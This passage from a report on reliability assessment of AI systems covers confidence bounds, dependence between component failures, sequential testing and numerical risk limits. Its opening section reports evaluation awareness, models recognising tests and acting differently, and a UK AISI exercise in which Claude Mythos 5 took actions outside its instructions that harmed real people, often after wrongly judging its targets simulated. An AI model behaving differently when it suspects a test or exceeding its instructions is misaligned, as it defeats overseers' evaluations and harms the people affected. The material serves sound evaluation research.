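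A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. This result measures the model's ability to tell tests from real use, which need not affect its behavior.

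According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report also found that models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behavior, and that current measures of this awareness are imperfect. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, cites the company's finding that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

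Models can also treat a real situation as a test. In 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

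XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the replayed situation, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the models recognizing the evaluation. If they recognized it, the lower rate of bad behavior may not carry over to use.

These findings undermine the assumption that a component fails as often in use as it does on the same tasks in a test. An analyst could try to correct for this by treating "looks like a test" as a feature of the case. In OpenAI's figures, at least 98.9 per cent of tests have that feature, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations do. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.93, and the additive correction raises A's limit from 0.0099 to about 0.94. The multiplicative correction does little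 better, because records that don't look like tests are at least 86 times as common in use as in tests. Both limits allow for the possibility that A fails only on cases that don't look like tests. The reports do not show that any model behaves this way, but a clean record on recognizable tests cannot exclude it.

Test recognition can also affect several components at once. If A and B both run models that behave better in tests than in use, their measured marginal failure probabilities are both too low, and so are the Fréchet bounds computed from them.

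### Sampling from real use

A team can avoid much of this by drawing cases at random from real use and scoring them. These cases have the right mix, the current version handles them, and they look like real use.

Teams usually watch such results as they arrive and act when the numbers look good, but a Clopper–Pearson limit is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Mandap and colleagues note that if a test with a 5 per cent error rate is repeated on *K* independent data sets, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^*K*, which is 51 per cent for 14 repetitions. Repeated checks of one growing data set share data, so this probability grows more slowly, but it still exceeds 5 per cent.

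Sequential limits remain valid however often the team looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a method based on betting. To show that a system meets the requirement of 1 failure in 1,000, the team bets against the hypothesis that every case has at least that chance of failure, given the results so far. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each case:

- after a pass, multiply the stake by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005;
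- after a failure, halve it.

If the hypothesis is true, the stake is not expected to grow, and a theorem Ville published in 1939 shows that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95 per cent confidence whenever the stake reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes 5,987 clean cases if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1,385. A fixed test needs only 2,995 clean cases, but it allows no failures and the team can check the results only once.

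The method doesn't assume that cases are independent, since the hypothesis concerns only the chance of failure on the next case. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the method falsely certified a system exactly at the limit in at most 4.7 per cent of runs.

However, rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the chance of failure was below 1 in 1,000 at some point. Bhardwaj and colleagues added 340 consecutive failures after a certificate had been issued, and it remained in force, as the theory allows. A team therefore needs a separate alarm for deterioration. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes one that sounds when the lower limit on the failure rate in use exceeds the upper limit from testing plus a tolerance. For A, with a tolerance of 0.005, it would sound when the lower limit passed 0.0149. Both methods depend on someone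 recognizing failures in live cases, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

Before release there is no real use to sample. A limited release can supply some, but the system's failures may harm the people who take part. If a system fails on 0.99% of cases, 2,995 live cases will include about 30 failures. Simulating use with earlier conversations avoids this harm and gives the system fewer signs that it is being tested. In OpenAI's study, three measures of test awareness in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

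But an agent that edits files or sends requests cannot safely act on live systems during a simulation, so another model has to imitate its tools' responses. Earlier conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Sampling conversations after release could find such a failure only after it had happened.

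## Whether the intervals are narrow enough to decide

Even when the test cases represent actual use, an interval settles a decision only if it lies entirely on one side of the requirement. In the running example, A and B each passed 300 separate cases, and the requirement is that the system fail on at most 1 case in 1,000. The table shows each method's result for A and B as a redundant pair. Methods that need a limit for each component use the 97.5 per cent limit, 0.0122, so that both limits hold with 95 per cent confidence.

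| Method | What it assumes | Upper limit | At most 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence product | Failures are independent | 0.00015 | Yes |
| Beta factor of 0.05 | A twentieth of failures have a shared cause | 0.0007 | Yes |
| Beta factor of 0.10 | A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 0.0013 | Not shown |
| Gaussian copula | One common factor with a loading of 0.8 | 0.0028 | Not shown |
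| Beta factor of 0.46 | Nearly half of failures have a shared cause | 0.0057 | Not shown |
| Fréchet bounds | Nothing about dependence | 0.0122 | Not shown |
| Joint failure count | Nothing about dependence, but both components must run on the same 300 cases | 0.0099 | Not shown |
| Conservative Bayesian | 90% confidence that A fails on at most 1 case in 2,000 | 0.00063 (expected value) | Yes |
| Conservative Bayesian | 50% confidence in the same claim | 0.0014 (expected value) | Not shown |

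Every "yes" depends on an assumption that the tests did not confirm, either that failures are independent, that few of them share a cause, or that A is probably very reliable. Where the answer is "not shown", the pair may still be reliable enough, because the tests are also consistent with a pair that never fails. The two Bayesian figures are expected values, and neither of the beliefs behind them would give an assessor 95 per cent confidence that the pair meets the requirement.

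Pooling the two clean records lowers the Fréchet limit to 0.0050, which is still five times too high. For two of the models, pooling brings the limit within the requirement, to 0.0005 with a beta factor of 0.10 and to 0.0009 with the copula. An analyst who models the dependence should therefore check whether the test results were independent enough to pool.

If A and B form a series pair, no assumption about their dependence is enough to decide. The limit on the pair's failure probability is 0.0244 if their failures never coincide and 0.0122 if they always do.

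### Too few tests or unknown dependence

The redundant pair's interval is wide partly because there were few tests and partly because nobody knows how the failures coincide. A clean record hides the difference, since more clean cases would push every limit towards zero. The two causes separate when components sometimes fail. Suppose A and B each fail on exactly 1 test case in 500, however many cases they run on:

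| Cases for each component | Failures for each | Pair's limit, no assumption | Pair's limit, independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.0111 | 0.00012 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.0037 | 0.000014 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.0024 | 0.000006 |
| Unlimited | 1 in 500 | 0.0020 | 0.000004 |

With 500 test cases per component, the assumption-free interval for the system's failure probability runs from 0 to 0.0111. Unlimited testing would narrow it by 0.0091. The remaining width of 0.0020 comes entirely from unknown dependence and is still twice the permitted failure rate.

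Without an assumption about dependence, separate tests can therefore show that a redundant pair meets the requirement only if at least one component meets it alone. The second component then does nothing to lower the upper end of the interval. Separate tests can show that the pair is too unreliable only if the two failure rates add up to more than 1, because otherwise the lower end stays at zero. If the analyst could assume independence, 115 clean cases for each component would have been enough.

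Separate tests are more informative about a series pair. If each component fails on exactly 1 case in 500, the pair fails on between 0.0020 and 0.0040 of cases, so it misses the requirement whatever the dependence. Whether the pair meets the requirement depends on the unknown dependence only when the components' failure rates are close to the limit, for example when each fails on 1 case in 1,500.

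### A pressure tank with uncertain inputs

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, studied both causes of wide intervals together. They used the pressure tank from the discussion of fault trees. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts.

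They first gave every part an interval for its failure probability, such as 5 to 15 in 100,000 for the pressure switch. They then replaced the intervals for the three relays with c-boxes and asked how confident an analyst could be that the tank ruptures on at most 1 use in 10,000. The results were:

| Dependence between failures | Ruptures per 100,000 uses, interval inputs | Confidence in at most 1 in 10,000, p-box inputs |
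|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.95 to 4.05 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Mixed | 2.95 to 6.55 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown | 2.50 to 19.05 | 0 to 1 |

In the mixed case, they specified what an engineer might know: tank defects were independent of everything else, two of the parts failed together as often as possible, and the pressure switch had a correlation of 0.15 with the group of three parts. They assumed nothing about the relay that can cause a rupture by itself.

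With unknown dependence, the tank's failure probability lies between 0.000025 and 0.00019, so the limit of 0.0001 falls inside the interval. With p-box inputs, the analyst can't tell whether the tank meets the limit.

The "and" gate again accounts for almost all of the interval's width. The switch fails on up to 15 uses in 100,000, and the three other parts together fail on up to 22. If every switch failure coincides with a failure among those parts, this gate adds 15 ruptures per 100,000 uses, compared with 0.003 under independence. Assuming independence only at this gate gives an interval of 2.50 to 4.05, while assuming it everywhere except this gate leaves the upper end at 19.

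The analyst doesn't need full independence to clear the tank. With the interval inputs, the upper bound on the failure probability stays below 10 in 100,000 if the correlation at the "and" gate is no more than about 0.32, even with no assumption about dependence at the other gates.

An engineer who reports such a correlation also needs to name the model it belongs to, because the same coefficient can change the number of added ruptures by a factor of several hundred. In the mixed case, 0.15 is the ordinary correlation between two events that either happen or don't, and it adds 2.5 ruptures per 100,000 uses. The earlier analysis of this tank also used a coefficient of 0.15 at the gate, but in a Frank copula, which gives much weaker dependence between rare events, so the gate added only about 0.004 ruptures per 100,000 uses.

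Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish dependence between failures from dependence between the analyst's uncertainties about the failure rates. For the tank, they varied only the dependence between failures. In a separate example with two c-boxes, they treated the failures as independent and varied the dependence between the uncertainties, which also changed the result greatly. They observe that analysts generally assume the uncertainties are independent without discussing it.

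### When the bounds exclude nothing

For a series system, the lowest possible probability that all *m* components pass is the sum of their pass rates minus (*m* − 1), or zero if that is negative. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this floor is zero whenever the average pass rate is at most 1 − 1/*m*. Equivalently, it is zero whenever the components' failure probabilities add up to 1 or more. For the floor to be above zero, the average pass rate has to exceed 50 per cent for two components, 75 per cent for four, 90 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred.

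Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a pass rate of about 61 per cent for one model. If each agent in a chain passes at that rate and the dependence between them is unknown, the lower bound on the probability that all of them pass is 0.22 for two agents and zero for three.

A long chain of reliable components can also have a vacuous floor if the analyst combines separate confidence limits. With 300 clean cases for each component and the Bonferroni rule, the limits add up to more than 1 once the chain has 45 components. Pooling would keep the total at about 0.010, so the vacuous floor here comes from how the analyst combined the limits, not from unknown dependence.

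Chains and redundant systems also differ in how far independence is from the worst case. If the analyst knows the marginals exactly, the possible failure probabilities are:

| System | Each component fails on | Lowest | Independence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 10 | 0.01 of cases | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| Chain of 10 | 0.10 of cases | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Redundant pair | 0.01 of cases | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
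| Three redundant components | 0.01 of cases | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

For the chain with reliable components, the worst-case failure probability is hardly higher than under independence. Most of the interval lies below the independence value, because overlapping failures would make the chain more reliable. A cautious decision-maker therefore loses little by using the upper end. For redundant components, the worst-case failure probability is 100 or 10,000 times higher than under independence, so the decision may depend entirely on how often the components fail together.

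The gap is smaller when redundant components fail often. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a two-out-of-three vote among agents that each pass 61 per cent of tasks. The vote would fail on 34 per cent of tasks if the agents failed independently, and on about 37 per cent under one joint distribution that matches the measured association. The pass rates alone are consistent with any failure rate from 8.5 to 58.5 per cent. Assuming independence is not far wrong in this example, but the interval that assumes nothing about dependence is too wide to be of much use.

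### Accept, reject or gather more evidence

An interval allows three decisions:

- accept the system if the upper end is at or below the requirement;
- reject it if the lower end is above the requirement;
- otherwise, gather more evidence, change the system or restrict its use.

The redundant pair falls in the third group because 0.001 lies between 0 and 0.0122. Srivastava calls such a claim unresolved and does not allow deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. A restricted release is allowed only if a tested control outside the model prevents the failure from reaching people. Releasing the system to a small share of users does not satisfy this rule, because it exposes fewer people but does not protect those it does expose.

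A tester can settle the example by running A and B on the same 2,995 cases. If they never fail together, the pair's failure probability is at most 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. Separate tests with pooling need only 1,498 cases for each component, half as many runs in total, but neither component may fail. Suppose A and B each fail on 1 case in 200, independently of each other. They would pass the joint test 93 per cent of the time but both separate tests only about 3 times in 10 million. The joint test accounts for redundancy because it allows one component to fail when the other does not.

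A strict rule also rejects good systems. A guide to conformity assessment from ISO/IEC (2012), the international standards bodies, describes setting acceptance limits to balance the risk of accepting an item that does not conform against the risk of rejecting one that does. In the joint test, a pair that only just misses the requirement has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, but a pair that fails on 1 case in 2,000, half the permitted rate, still has only a 22 per cent chance.

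A tester can improve these odds by running more cases and allowing one joint failure, but has to choose this plan before starting. With 4,742 shared cases and at most one joint failure, the chance of wrongly accepting a pair at the limit is still 5 per cent. The chance of acceptance rises from 22 to 31 per cent for a pair that fails on 1 case in 2,000, and from 74 to 92 per cent for one that fails on 1 in 10,000.

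### Choosing the next test

*Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) recommends a method called pinching to find which missing information matters most when a claim is unresolved. The analyst treats one input as if it were known exactly, or more precisely than it is, recalculates the interval and records how much it narrows. The analyst then restores that input and tries the next one. The analyst can pinch dependence in the same way, by replacing "unknown" with a specific assumption.

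In one example, an analyst adds two uncertain quantities without assuming anything about their dependence. The area between the edges of the resulting p-box measures the uncertainty in the sum. Replacing either quantity's p-box with a precise distribution reduced this area by about 33 per cent, and assuming independence reduced it by about 30 per cent. Learning about the dependence could therefore reduce the uncertainty nearly as much as learning about either quantity.

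For the running example, pinching gives:

| What the analyst pretends to know | Redundant pair | Series pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0 to 0.0122 | 0 to 0.0244 |
| A fails on exactly 1 case in 500 | 0 to 0.0020 | 0.0020 to 0.0142 |
| A and B each fail on exactly 1 case in 500 | 0 to 0.0020 | 0.0020 to 0.0040 |
| Failures are independent | 0 to 0.00015 | 0 to 0.0243 |

For the series pair, knowing that failures are independent would hardly change the interval, so the tester should run more cases on the individual components. For the redundant pair, independence is the only entry in the table that would settle the question. No test can establish independence at such low failure rates, so the tester should next run A and B on the same cases and count joint failures, which directly bounds the probability that both fail.

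Ferson and Tucker list several pitfalls of pinching, including that the result can depend on the value the analyst chooses. If A failed on exactly 1 case in 2,000 instead of 1 in 500, the redundant pair would meet the requirement without any information about dependence. In their example with unknown dependence, pinching one quantity to different precise distributions reduced the uncertainty by 0 to 66 per cent. Someone could make a particular test look worthwhile by choosing a favourable value or distribution, so the analyst should report results for a range of choices.

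Fixing one input at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Once the analyst knows that A fails on 1 case in 500, learning that B has the same failure rate does not narrow the redundant pair's interval. The reductions from fixing each input do not add up to 100 per cent, and the method does not account for the cost of each test.

### Numerical limits for AI systems

All of these decisions require a number to compare with the interval, and established safety industries often have one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failure conditions in US aviation. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can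 perform certain dangerous tasks. An upper bound on a failure probability cannot show whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates in several forms, including a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix and a probability distribution. It also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the assessment and in the effectiveness of safeguards. The upper end of an interval could supply part of that margin, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers' frameworks often leave the margin out.

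Some AI documents do state numerical limits. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives its top grade to systems with at most 0.1 per cent unsafe responses. This is the same figure as in the running example, but the grade uses the observed percentage, not an upper confidence limit. In a test with 10,000 independent prompts, a system could give up to 10 unsafe responses and still earn the top grade. A system with a true rate of 0.12 per cent would do so about 35 per cent of the time. A rule that required the 95 per cent upper confidence limit to be at most 0.1 per cent would allow only 4 unsafe responses. The percentage also describes responses to the benchmark's prompts, which may not resemble a system's actual use.

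The AI company xAI set much looser limits in its August 2025 risk management framework. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in MASK, an honesty benchmark. xAI published a newer framework in June 2026, so these limits may no longer apply.

A few hundred tests are plenty to support a limit of 1 in 20, which takes only 59 tests without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. If the running example had this requirement, A and B would meet it as a redundant pair or a series pair, however their failures coincide. The blog post argues that thresholds like these are nearly meaningless, because meeting them provides little evidence that a model is safe.
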